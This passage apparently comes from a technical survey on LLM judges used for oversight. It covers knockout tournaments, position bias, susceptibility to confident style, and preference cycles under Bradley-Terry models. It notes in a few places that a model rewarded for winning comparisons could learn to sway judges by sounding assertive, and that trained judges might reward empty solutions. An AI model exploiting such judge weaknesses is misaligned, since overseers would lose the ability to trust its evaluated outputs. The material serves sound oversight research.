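The tournament with only a general question did worse than pass-or-fail verdicts on separate aspects in nine of the ten rows, and worse than taking the most common answer in six. Averaged over the eight rows with percentages, adding the aspects to the tournament raised accuracy by 6.3 points, and switching from pass-or-fail verdicts to comparisons on the same aspects raised it by 3.6.

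Guan and Du also ran the general question once per match instead of five times. Five votes were better than one in every row, but usually by less than 3 points. We would expect such a small gain if a judge tends to repeat its mistakes when asked the same question again. Asking about five different criteria instead gives it five chances to notice different things.

The study didn't test a general pass-or-fail judge, so it can't show how much pairwise comparison helps when the judge isn't given separate criteria. The pass-or-fail baseline is also coarse, because a solution can get only zero to five approvals and ties are common. Graded scores on each aspect would have been a stronger test. An overseer should therefore try writing better criteria for direct scoring before running a tournament.

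The tournament also takes more computation. With eight candidates, it needs 70 calls (seven matches, five aspects and two orders), compared with 40 for the pass-or-fail verdicts. Each call contains two solutions instead of one, so the tournament uses up to 3.5 times as many input tokens overall. Guan and Du put the ratio at up to about four for larger pools. The rounds have to run one after another, while all the pass-or-fail verdicts can run at once.

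### What a knockout can guarantee

A knockout suits a task where only first place matters, but it is a poor way to measure confidence in every answer. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* that, under two assumptions, a knockout's chance of failure on a given problem can be made as small as we like.

- The model has some chance p, above zero, of writing a correct solution.
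- For every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect solution, the judge picks the correct one with a probability of at least q, which is above 50%.

Repeated verdicts also have to be independent. If N candidates enter and the majority of K verdicts decides each match, the probability that the winner is wrong is at most

(1 − p)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ × exp(−2K × (q − 0.5)²)

The first term is the chance that no candidate is correct. The second is an upper bound on the chance that a correct candidate loses to an incorrect one in any round. Suppose that 20% of solutions are correct, the judge is right 80% of the time, and 16 solutions enter. With 20 verdicts per match, the bound is 2.8% + 10.9%, or about 14%. With 40 verdicts per match, it falls to about 3%, and the tournament takes 600 comparisons.

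A second theorem shows that adding candidates is enough, even with one verdict per match. If a share s of the solutions in a round is correct, a match has two correct solutions with probability s² and one of each kind with probability 2s(1 − s). The share of correct solutions in the next round is then at least

s² + 2s(1 − s) × q

In the same example, the share of correct candidates rises from 20% to 30%, 42%, 57% and 71% over four rounds, so the winner among 16 candidates is correct at least 71% of the time. With 64 candidates and 63 comparisons, the winner is correct about 92% of the time.

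The assumption about the judge is hard to satisfy because it must hold for every pair. If the judge consistently prefers one persuasive wrong solution to the correct ones, repeating the matches makes the wrong solution more likely to win. Adding candidates doesn't reliably help either, because it also raises the chance of including such a solution.

Chen and colleagues therefore also analyse a league, where each candidate meets several random opponents and the one with the highest average win rate is chosen. This works only if some correct solutions have a higher average win rate than every incorrect one. The league can succeed even when the judge gets particular pairs wrong, but it fails if the judge prefers an incorrect solution to nearly every opponent.

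On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, a mixture of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 answered 45% correctly with one solution per question and 55% with a knockout tournament among 64 solutions. The researchers then selected questions where some but not all of the solutions were correct and the judge had picked the correct solution in most matches against an incorrect one. In new runs on these questions, accuracy rose from 55% to 80%. An overseer can't select these questions without knowing the correct answers, so the theorem doesn't give the overseer a way to determine how far to trust a particular winner.

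A knockout can pick the correct solution even when the model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the answer right, a case where taking the most common answer fails. With the mixture of models, a knockout among 8 solutions was more accurate than a majority vote among 64. But Guan and Du's tournament with a general question, which they describe as the closest to this method, was often less accurate than taking the most common answer. The judge has to be tested on each kind of task to see whether it meets the assumption.

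### When every candidate is wrong

A tournament produces a winner even when every candidate is wrong, which is often the case on hard problems. When GPT-5.2 wrote 16 solutions to each HMMT problem, Guan and Du found that all 16 were wrong on 57% of the problems. The tournament picked a wrong solution when a correct one was available on only 1.1% of the problems, so nearly all of its wrong answers came from problems with no correct candidate.

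A top rating doesn't mean that a solution is correct, since the least bad of 16 wrong solutions can win every match and get the same rating as a perfect one. Zhou and colleagues' prompt tells the judge to choose the program that needs fewer changes if both seem wrong. That is sensible when the next step is to rewrite the programs, but it means that a program that is only close to working can get a high rating.

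In *V1*, the judge rates both solutions in a pair from 1 to 10, so low ratings throughout a tournament would be a sign that all the solutions may be wrong. But Singh and colleagues discard this information, because their score uses only the winner and the difference between the ratings. A win by 2 to 1 counts as much as a win by 10 to 9. Their trained judge may also be less likely to give low ratings to two wrong solutions, because they left such pairs out of its training. They did this because the model could otherwise learn to write empty solutions that were easy to judge.

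If the system submits the winner whenever its score passes a threshold, adding candidates can lead it to accept more wrong answers, since each additional wrong candidate could pass by mistake. In the *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* experiments, the number of unacceptable responses accepted more than doubled as the pool grew from 1 to 32. The paper proposes generating responses in small batches and stopping when one scores above zero by a set margin, where zero is fixed by the outside option, a standing alternative to the responses. The system can decline to answer if no response meets that margin. This reduced false acceptances by 70% compared with ordinary selection. The method requires a scoring model trained on examples where people rejected every response.

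An easier check is to ask the judge directly whether the winner is correct. Suppose half the winners are correct, as on Zhou and colleagues' hard problems, and the judge passes 96.4% of correct programs and 37.8% of wrong ones, as in their 500 pairs. A winner that passes is then correct about 72% of the time, and one that fails is correct about 5% of the time. These figures are probably too optimistic, because a wrong program that has won a tournament is likely to be more convincing than the average wrong program. To get the real figures, an overseer has to label a sample of past winners, including some from pools where every candidate was wrong.

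## Position bias and other effects of showing two answers together

Showing a judge two answers at once can cause errors that don't arise when it sees only one. Of these errors, researchers have studied position bias the most. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found strong position bias in every judge it tested, and most favoured the answer shown first.

Researchers measure position bias by showing the judge every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. If the judge picks the same answer both times, the order didn't decide the verdict. If it picks the same position both times, it has chosen each answer once, so the two verdicts together give no information about which answer is better.

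In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran this test on 15 models from 2023 and 2024, using a set of software development tasks and MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions. They also repeated some comparisons without swapping the answers, to check that the verdicts weren't random. The strongest judges gave the same verdict at least 95% of the time. But after a swap, the 15 judges kept the same winner in only 57% to 82% of MT-Bench pairs.

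Reversals became more common as the two answers approached equal quality, but part of this pattern comes from how Shi and colleagues measured the gap in quality. They estimated it from the judge's own verdicts, counting a reversal as half a win for each answer. If half of the verdicts reverse, the win rate must lie between 25% and 75%, so a judge that reverses often cannot show a large gap. Reversals should still be more common between close answers if position gives an answer a fixed advantage, because that advantage can overturn a verdict only when the judge's preference between the answers is weaker.

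### Reversals in recent judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured reversals in 17 judges, including several released in early 2026. They turned off or limited built-in reasoning in most of the models that have it. On average, 9.9% of verdicts reversed on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, which pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones. The table shows eight of the judges.

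| Judge | Reversals, MT-Bench | Reversals, JudgeBench | Accuracy, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 8.5% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.8% | 18.8% | 79% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.4% | 83% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% | 68% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% | 65% |

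The two most accurate judges reversed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, while the two least accurate reversed theirs two to three times as often on JudgeBench. A JudgeBench pair is an easy choice for a judge that can find the mistake, but close to a tie for one that can't.

Repeating comparisons in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study, yet swapping the answers reversed more than a third of its JudgeBench verdicts. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) reports the same pattern in four small open models. With randomness switched off, repeating 100 comparisons changed no verdicts, but swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. On 534 JudgeBench pairs, verdicts that stayed the same after a swap were right 60% to 69% of the time. When a swap reversed the verdict,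 the one from the original order was right 47% to 51% of the time. Verdicts that survived a swap were therefore more reliable, but at least three in ten of them were still wrong with these judges.

Even a strong judge can often reverse its verdict when two very similar texts are shown in the opposite order. For *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published machine learning papers and had a model plant one methodological flaw in a copy of each. The edit typically changed 2% of the text. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the sounder design in about 66% of single comparisons, but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. These figures imply that its verdict reversed on about 46% of pairs, compared with 2% on JudgeBench. For the newer Claude Opus 5, the corresponding figures imply reversals on 16% to 20% of pairs. The *Tampered ML* rates are probably higher than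 they would be for similar texts in general, because the researchers removed the pairs that a panel of models solved in both orders.

When Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, according to another model that checked it. Ebadian and colleagues conclude that these successes are usually not lucky guesses. But the flaw is almost the only difference between the two designs, so a model that chose by position would probably mention it too. In one published example, a judge criticized a design for excluding certain failures, then praised the same exclusion after the designs swapped places.

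### The favoured position can change

A judge that favours the first position on one task may favour the second on another. Guan and Du recorded how often GPT-5-mini preferred the solution shown first on HMMT problems. It did so 35% of the time when comparing GPT-5.2's solutions and 68% of the time when comparing Qwen3-8B's. (The judge could also decline to choose, which might explain part of the low rate but not the high one.)

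In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a judge compared pairs of items for two political science studies. When the order of the items was swapped, the judge reversed 8.8% of its verdicts in one study and 8.5% in the other. It slightly favoured the second position in the first study and had almost no overall preference in the other. The final scores from the two orders still had a correlation of 0.982. Each item took part in several comparisons, so an occasional reversal on a close pair had little effect on its score.

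### What the bias does to probabilities

The Bradley-Terry model can include position as a constant, g, which the answer shown first adds to its lead:

P(i beats j when i is first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j + g)))

If g is 0.8, the first of two equal answers wins 69% of the time. A negative g favours the answer shown second. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated negative position constants for three judges comparing summaries: −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If these constants are on the same scale as g, Haiku picks the second of two equal summaries 91% of the time.

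Suppose answer A is rated 1 point above answer B, so an unbiased judge would prefer A 73% of the time. With g at 0.8, A wins 86% of the time when it comes first and 55% when it comes second. If A is always shown in the same position, its estimated win rate will be 86% or 55% instead of 73%. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, for example, a reference answer always came first, so any position bias would have shifted every candidate's win rate in the same direction.

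Randomizing the order stops the bias from favoring either answer, but it also pulls the probabilities toward 50%. If A's true probability of winning is 73%, the judge gives it 86% when it comes first and 55% when it comes second. The average is only 70%, because coming second lowers A's probability by 18 percentage points and coming first raises it by 13. With g at 0.8, true leads of 1, 2 and 3 rating points look like leads of 0.87, 1.78 and 2.74. This shrinkage is nearly proportional, so a calibration curve fitted on labelled anchor items can correct most of it with a steeper slope. A larger bias distorts the probabilities more. With a constant of 2.35 in either direction, a true 73% looks like 59%.

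Some answers can also gain an advantage by coming first more often by chance. An answer that comes first in seven of its ten comparisons gains about 0.3 rating points when g is 0.8. An overseer can prevent this without adding comparisons by scheduling each answer to come first in half of its comparisons.

### Comparing the remedies

The table shows what each remedy does to the same pair, with a true probability of 73% and g at 0.8.

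| Remedy | Calls per pair | Estimate | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | 70% | Flattening, and luck in who comes first |
| Balanced order | 1 | 70% | Flattening |
| Fitted constant | 1 | 73% | Bias that varies between tasks or pairs |
| Both orders, disagreement counts as a tie | 2 | 70% | Flattening |
| Both orders, disagreements discarded | 2 | 79–88% | Exaggerated differences |
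| Both orders, probabilities averaged | 2 | 70% | Flattening, and the judge's own miscalibration |
| Both orders, log-odds averaged | 2 | 73% | The judge's own miscalibration |

A tie here counts as half a win for each answer. Discarding comparisons where the two orders disagree makes the ratings overconfident. If errors in the two orders are independent, discarding disagreements multiplies the odds of A winning in each order. Odds of about 6 to 1 in one order and 1.2 to 1 in the other become 7.4 to 1, which puts A's estimated chance of winning at 88%. If the judge's random errors are the same in both orders, the estimate is 79%, which is still too high.

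Averaging requires the judge to give a probability with each verdict. The model's log-odds in the two orders are 1.8 and 0.2, so their average is the true difference of 1. Averaging recovers this difference only if the judge's probabilities follow the formula, and many judges state confidence that is too high or nearly constant. Order can affect stated confidence even when the verdict doesn't change. On pairs they judged correctly in both orders, several models in the *Tampered ML* tests were less confident when the sound design came second.

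Fitting a single constant per judge, like the "home advantage" that Fathullah and Gales fitted, may not be enough to correct position bias. If an overseer pooled GPT-5-mini's verdicts on the two sets of HMMT solutions, its opposite position biases would largely cancel, and the fitted constant could be close to zero even though the verdicts on both sets were still biased. Fitting a separate constant for each task and source of answers avoids this, provided each has enough comparisons.

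Even with the right constant, bias makes some comparisons less informative. The information in a verdict between equal answers, p × (1 − p), falls from 0.25 to 0.21 when the first answer wins 69% of the time. At a constant of 2.35, it falls to 0.08, so the tournament needs about three times as many comparisons for the same precision. Replacing such a judge may be more efficient than correcting for its bias.

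Judging a pair again in the swapped order may be less useful than a comparison with a new opponent, because many mistakes recur in both orders. A reasonable default is to balance the order, fit a constant, and swap only the close pairs that affect an important decision. *Pinned and Still Unstable* also recommends swapping a few near-ties instead of the whole set. An overseer with access to a model's internals might be able to predict which pairs to swap. Shaik and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations recorded just before the first verdict, and it predicted reversals with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.85. They haven't tested how many calls this would save.

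Uncorrected position bias can also create cycles among a judge's preferences. However, none of the remedies corrects a mistake the judge makes in both orders, such as preferring the answer that sounds more confident.

### Does comparing give style more weight?

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether judges are more easily swayed by style when they compare responses than when they score them one at a time. They used four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters as judges. Another model, instructed not to change the facts, rewrote responses to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering. Each pairwise verdict combined both orders of the responses, so a simple preference for one position is unlikely to explain the results.

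In one experiment, the judges chose between two MT-Bench responses. The researchers then had the losing response rewritten in one of the three styles and asked again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the responses, but in only 9% when they scored each response from 1 to 7.

These figures don't show that 35% of the verdicts became wrong, because the rewriting model, o3-mini, was stronger than the models behind most of the original responses and may have improved some of them. A low flip rate can also mean that the scores are insensitive, since a judge that gave every response the same score would never flip.

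A second experiment is more convincing because a program could check the answers. Each of 400 prompts contained a question and three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and the judges assessed only whether a response followed the rules. When two responses followed all the rules and differed only in style, judges scoring them separately gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but judges comparing them declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt offered that option.

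Tripathi and colleagues also compared a response that followed every rule with an assertive one that broke some of them. Comparisons by the two larger judges became much less accurate when the assertive response broke only one or two rules. Accuracy based on separate scores hardly changed, so those scores still reflected the broken rules. This is a problem for oversight because a model could learn to win comparisons by sounding confident.

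Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *The Comparative Trap* that the better method depends on the kind of pair. They used 319 pairs from LLMBar, where one response follows the instruction and the other looks good but doesn't, and 1,131 human judgments of ordinary MT-Bench responses. The table shows how often the judges agreed with people.

| Judge | LLMBar, scored | LLMBar, compared | MT-Bench, scored | MT-Bench, compared |
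|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

On the deceptive pairs, comparing the answers did worse than scoring them separately for every judge in the table, but the difference shrank from 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o. On ordinary pairs, comparing did better. The way the researchers computed scores may explain part of that reversal. On LLMBar, they averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, which makes ties rare. On MT-Bench, they used the single score the model wrote, so separate scoring probably lost some accuracy to ties.

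The judges often chose the worse response even when they identified a weakness in it. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts on LLMBar and found that 64 accurately described a weakness of the worse response. In these cases, the judge gave other qualities more weight than following the instruction.

Both papers used judges released in 2024 or earlier, and newer models may resist some of these effects. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found almost no correlation between the difference in the responses' lengths and the verdict (at most about 0.01 for any judge). But they didn't compare responses with padded versions of the same text, so differences in quality could have hidden an effect of length. Other surface features still mislead recent judges. Ebadian and colleagues found that leading models sometimes preferred a flawed experiment because it was more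 specific or followed common practice. One judge identified an information leak in a design but preferred that design because it disclosed the leak.

### When a comparison exposes a mistake

Comparing two answers may draw a judge's attention to whatever differs between them, which helps when the main difference is a mistake and hurts when it is tone. Guan and Du give a helpful example from an HMMT problem about arranging seven numbers around a circle. Two solutions followed nearly the same steps, but one didn't count rotations as different arrangements and got 8 instead of 56. The judge preferred the correct solution under four of the five prompts and had no preference under the fifth. The example doesn't show that the same judge would have missed the error in a single solution, but the conflicting totals make it obvious where to look.

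In four of their tasks, the majority of the judge's votes favoured the correct solution in 78% to 92% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one. Zhou and colleagues' programming experiment is better evidence for comparing, because comparisons beat direct verdicts on the same pairs. Correctness in these tasks depends on specific steps that a judge can check, and the wrong solutions were genuine attempts rather than texts written to mislead.

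Comparing two answers side by side is most promising when a capable judge has precise criteria and the answers differ more in substance than in style. Scoring each answer separately is safer when the judge is weak, when the answers are equally good, or when the writer has an incentive to sound convincing, as a model does if its training rewards it for winning comparisons. An overseer can check which case applies by taking labelled pairs of correct and incorrect answers, rewriting the incorrect ones in a more confident tone, and seeing which method loses more accuracy.

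The two methods can also work together. In PREPAIR, Jeong and colleagues' procedure, the judge first analyses each answer on its own, then reads both analyses before choosing. On LLMBar, this raised comparison accuracy from 36% to 54% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 68% to 78% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 85.9% to 86.2% for GPT-4o. On ordinary MT-Bench pairs, it made little difference for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini each lost about 3 points. The judge can reuse each analysis against every opponent, so a tournament of 100 answers with 500 comparisons needs only 100 extra calls and somewhat longer prompts.

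## Intransitive preferences: cycles among a judge's verdicts

A judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even if swapping the order of the two answers never changes its verdicts. No set of ratings can reproduce such a cycle.

### Cycles in verdicts and cycles in probabilities

Suppose a judge prefers A to B in 70% of comparisons, B to C in 70%, and A to C in 80%. These probabilities give the order A, B, C. But if we run each comparison only once, the judge will sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This cycle is due to chance, and it usually disappears when we repeat the comparisons and take the majority verdict for each pair. If the judge instead prefers C to A 70% of the time, the probabilities themselves form a cycle, and repeating the comparisons will make it clearer rather than remove it.

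Weak stochastic transitivity rules out cycles in the probabilities. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must also beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A's win rate against C to be at least the higher of the other two win rates. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) explains that the Bradley-Terry model is stricter still, because any two of the win rates determine the third. If A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each, weak transitivity requires A to beat C at least 50% of the time, strong transitivity requires at least 73%, and Bradley-Terry requires 88%.

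### How many cycles noise alone produces

Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and each comparison is independently right with probability q. A cycle can arise in two ways.

- Only the comparison between A and C is wrong, with probability q² × (1 − q).
- Only the comparison between A and C is right, with probability q × (1 − q)².

The two probabilities add up to q × (1 − q). A judge that is right 90% of the time therefore produces cycles in 9% of triples, and one that is right 80% of the time produces them in 16%. Coin flips produce cycles in 25%. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general formula that lets the three comparisons differ in difficulty. For three answers spaced 1 rating point apart in a Bradley-Terry model, the formula gives a cycle rate of 13%.

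Coin flips also produce nearly the maximum number of cycles in a large pool, because no complete set of verdicts can have cycles in much more than 25% of its triples. The limit is higher in small pools. For six answers, it is 40%, or 8 of the 20 triples. Qian and colleagues report an average rate of 44% when judges compared six chat responses for how engaging they were. Their count must therefore include something besides cycles in a single set of verdicts, most likely pairs where the judge chose the same position after the answers were swapped.

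Most published rates are far below 25%. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles. On coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cycles, depending on the judge, and a third to a half of the articles had at least one cycle. The share of articles is much higher because eight summaries form 56 triples, so even a 1% rate means about one cycle for every two articles.

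Guan and Du checked each criterion in their tournaments separately and found that 89% to 98% of triples were transitive, so 2% to 11% were cycles. These low cycle rates are weaker evidence of accurate judging than they seem. Many triples must have contained only correct or only incorrect solutions, and a judge that chose at random in those triples would produce cycles in 25% of them. To produce so few cycles, the judges must often have declared no preference or consistently preferred something other than correctness.

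How researchers select triples also changes the baseline. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. But it treats some triples that can't form a cycle as untestable. If the rates leave those triples out, coin-flip verdicts would form cycles in more than 25% of the remaining triples.

Other measures produce much larger numbers from the same verdicts. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 68% non-transitivity for Qwen2.5-Max, measured as the share of answers that belong to a group connected by cycles. If a judge ranks seven answers consistently except that the last one beats the first, that single verdict puts all seven in one cyclic group. The measure then gives 100%, although only 5 of the 35 triples (14%) are cycles. *ELSPR* also counts a tie as a preference in both directions,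 which creates more of these groups.

They then used the measure to filter training data, removing verdicts that conflicted with a ranking based on each answer's wins, and trained small judges on the rest. The share of answers in cyclic groups fell from 64% to 51%, but the judges' agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

### Causes other than noise

Position bias can create a cycle among equally good answers. If a judge always picks the answer shown first, and the pairs appear as A then B, B then C, and C then A, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If the order is randomized, this judge produces cycles as often as coin flips would. Averaging the verdicts from both orders turns these cycles into ties.

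Cycles can also arise when quality has several dimensions and the judge weighs them differently in each pairing. Consider three answers.

| Answer | Errors | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Poor |
| B | 2 | Fair |
| C | 3 | Good |

Suppose answer B has one more error than A but is clearer, and C has one more error than B but is clearer still. A judge that ignores a difference of one error and picks the clearer answer, but treats a difference of two errors as decisive, will prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. Each verdict seems reasonable, and repeating the comparisons produces the same cycle. If the judge gave errors and clarity fixed weights, each answer would have a single total score, and ranking answers by that score can't produce a cycle.

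A vote among criteria can also produce cycles, even when the judge ranks the answers consistently on each one. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures of accuracy and efficiency as votes on which of two language models was better, and found widespread cycles. Separate criteria may still help in practice. In *Back to Blackwell* (2026), a judge compared responses to 100 prompts, either giving one overall preference based on a checklist or judging each checklist item separately. Separate judgments produced cycles on fewer prompts but didn't eliminate them.

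A judge may also switch between rankings from one call to the next. If a third of its verdicts follow the ranking A, B, C, a third follow B, C, A, and a third follow C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests for this pattern in seven open-weight models. The models compared every pair among 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas, 50 US cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and four wordings, with repeated samples.

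In nearly every combination of model and task, strong stochastic transitivity failed more often than noise around a single ranking could explain. The result also held within a single wording and presentation order. Failing this test is less serious than a cycle in the probabilities, and statistical significance doesn't measure how large the failures were.

The city task shows how this can affect confidence in factual answers. The statistical model that best fitted DeepSeek-R1 14B's verdicts contained several orders. Denver ranked third in two of them, which had a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the most heavily weighted order. Its true rank among US cities is 19th. A single rating would put Denver in between and hide the conflict. Newer models don't necessarily have this problem, since one order was enough to fit Gemma 4 31B's verdicts on both factual tasks. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge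 that they can't fully distinguish several orders from errors that are correlated across comparisons.

### Cycles and model rankings on AlpacaEval

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of cycles in judges' verdicts. The researchers used the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval, which normally ranks models by how often a judge prefers their responses to one baseline model's. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged each pair of responses twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the resulting probabilities.

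The table shows the percentage of prompts with inconsistent preferences among three models' responses. In the columns with ties, an average between 47.5% and 52.5% counts as a tie, and a pattern such as A beating B, B beating C, and A tying with C counts as inconsistent.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5 Turbo, ties | GPT-3.5 Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
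| All far apart | 4.0 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Best far ahead, other two close | 6.0 | 1.2 | 22.5 | 0.2 |
| Best two close, third far behind | 4.0 | 1.0 | 22.9 | 1.9 |
| All close | 8.5 | 2.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |

GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when all three models were close in quality, as expected from noise alone. Xu and colleagues conclude that the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is less transitive, but this depends on how they count. Without ties, it had few cycles, and it had fewer than GPT-4-Turbo when all three models were close. The researchers suggest that averaging the two orders cancelled most of its position bias, so that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer responses, determined the result. A judge that always prefers the longer response never produces a cycle, even if its verdicts are poor.

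GPT-4-Turbo's preferences also depended on the order of the responses. When the three models were close in quality, swapping the order left all three preferences unchanged on 217 prompts. Only one of those prompts had inconsistent preferences, compared with 67 of the other 588. This doesn't prove that position bias caused the inconsistencies, because responses of nearly equal quality make both more likely. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict raised the number of prompts with stable preferences from 217 to 301, but it also raised the number with inconsistent preferences from 68 to 153.

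When Xu and colleagues averaged over all prompts, the cycles disappeared, but the choice of baseline still affected the ranking. They ranked 20 models by win rate against each model in turn. 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 lists, and an average of 61% had the same rank in any two lists. Some of this movement could be sampling error. In one example, GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Bradley-Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo should win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. With 805 independent prompts, this 4-point gap is about one and a half standard errors.

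Xu and colleagues then ran a round robin among the 20 models, fitted Bradley-Terry ratings, and compared the resulting ranking with the one from people's votes on Chatbot Arena. The Spearman correlation between the rankings rose from 0.814 with a single baseline to 0.854 with the round robin. With a correction for response length, it rose from 0.950 to 0.964. The number of model pairs in the wrong order, out of 190, can be calculated from the paper's other correlation measure.

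| Method | Wrong pairs, uncorrected | Wrong pairs, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 35 | 17 |
| Round robin | 30 | 13 |

The length correction fixed many more pairs than the tournament did. The round robin also used ten times as many comparisons as the single baseline. More comparisons reduce noise whether or not there are cycles, so we can't attribute the whole gain to better handling of cycles.

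A schedule with fewer pairings worked almost as well as the round robin. It adds models one at a time and compares each mostly with models whose current ratings are close to its own. For 20 models, the published procedure needs 65 pairings instead of 190.

### What Bradley-Terry does with a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 80 of 100 comparisons. Each answer wins half of its comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every pair. It would also give equal ratings to three answers if the judge had no preference among them. More comparisons would make the estimates more precise, but the ratings still wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

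The fit can be worse when some pairs are never compared. If the tournament omits A against C, the model adds A's lead over B to B's lead over C and predicts that A will beat C 94% of the time, although the judge would choose A 20% of the time. Adaptive schedules skip most pairs, so they can miss such conflicts. In a knockout tournament, the draw determines which member of a cycle wins.

Cycles can also make a judge's stated probabilities harmful to the ranking. Qian and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to judges' comparisons of summaries, using either the probability for each pair or only the winner. If the probabilities followed the Bradley-Terry formula, both fits would give the same ranking. But for Qwen2.5-7B on coherence, the rank correlation with human judgments was 0.45 with the probabilities and 0.51 with only the winners. Discarding the probabilities generally improved the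 rankings more for judges with more cycles, except for Mistral 7B.

Using the probabilities worked better when the researchers combined eight small judges, with an average correlation of 0.494 against 0.473 for winners alone. They raised it to 0.505 by estimating a scale σ_k for each judge k:

P(i beats j, according to judge k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j) / σ_k))

A large σ_k means the judge's probabilities depend only weakly on differences in the shared ratings. The method estimates σ_k without labels, and judges with fewer cycles got smaller values (correlation 0.90). Qian and colleagues warn that if most judges are consistent and share a bias, the bias will remain in the combined ranking.

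### Checking for cycles

A small round robin is enough to estimate the cycle rate. Pokharel and colleagues used 30 items, which takes 435 comparisons and covers 4,060 triples. To estimate how many cycles noise alone would produce, an overseer can fit Bradley-Terry ratings, simulate verdicts from them, and count the cycles.

Pokharel and colleagues found that the cycle rate stayed constant as they included more people from their data on homelessness services and emergency care, and they argue from this that language models don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. In their version of the model, the rate falls towards zero as items are added, because the items are equally spaced and each new one extends the range of quality. Drawing a larger random sample from the same pool doesn't extend that range, and the expected cycle rate stays the same for any judge. Their result therefore supports using small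 samples, but it isn't evidence against Bradley-Terry.

Repeating each comparison in both presentation orders shows whether the cycles come from random noise. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, taking the majority of five verdicts per pair lowers the cycle rate from 16% to about 5%. If the rate hardly falls, the judge's underlying probabilities form cycles. This could still be because the judge repeats the same errors on isolated pairs, in which case the overall ranking may be nearly right, as in Braverman and Mossel's analysis of sorting without repeated comparisons.

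A goodness-of-fit test also uses the size of each preference. A simple version adds the log-odds that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Under Bradley-Terry, the sum is zero apart from sampling error. It is 4.2 for the 80% cycle above, but only −0.2 for Xu and colleagues' example with GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) develops formal tests that detect cyclical preferences much more reliably than a classical test based on counting cycles. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Bradley-Terry also implies that cycles in both directions are equally likely, so a triple whose cycles nearly always run the same way is another sign of misfit.

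If the model fits badly, the overseer can try one that gives each item several ratings and check whether it better predicts pairs left out of the fit. Chawla and colleagues did this with up to five orders per judge. Their model usually matched or beat one with a single order, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

A low cycle rate doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. Pokharel and colleagues tested three small models, and Llama 3 8B had the fewest cycles on all four datasets. But Qwen2.5 7B's rankings changed least when the researchers reran the tournament with different random pairs.

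### When a single confidence score stops making sense

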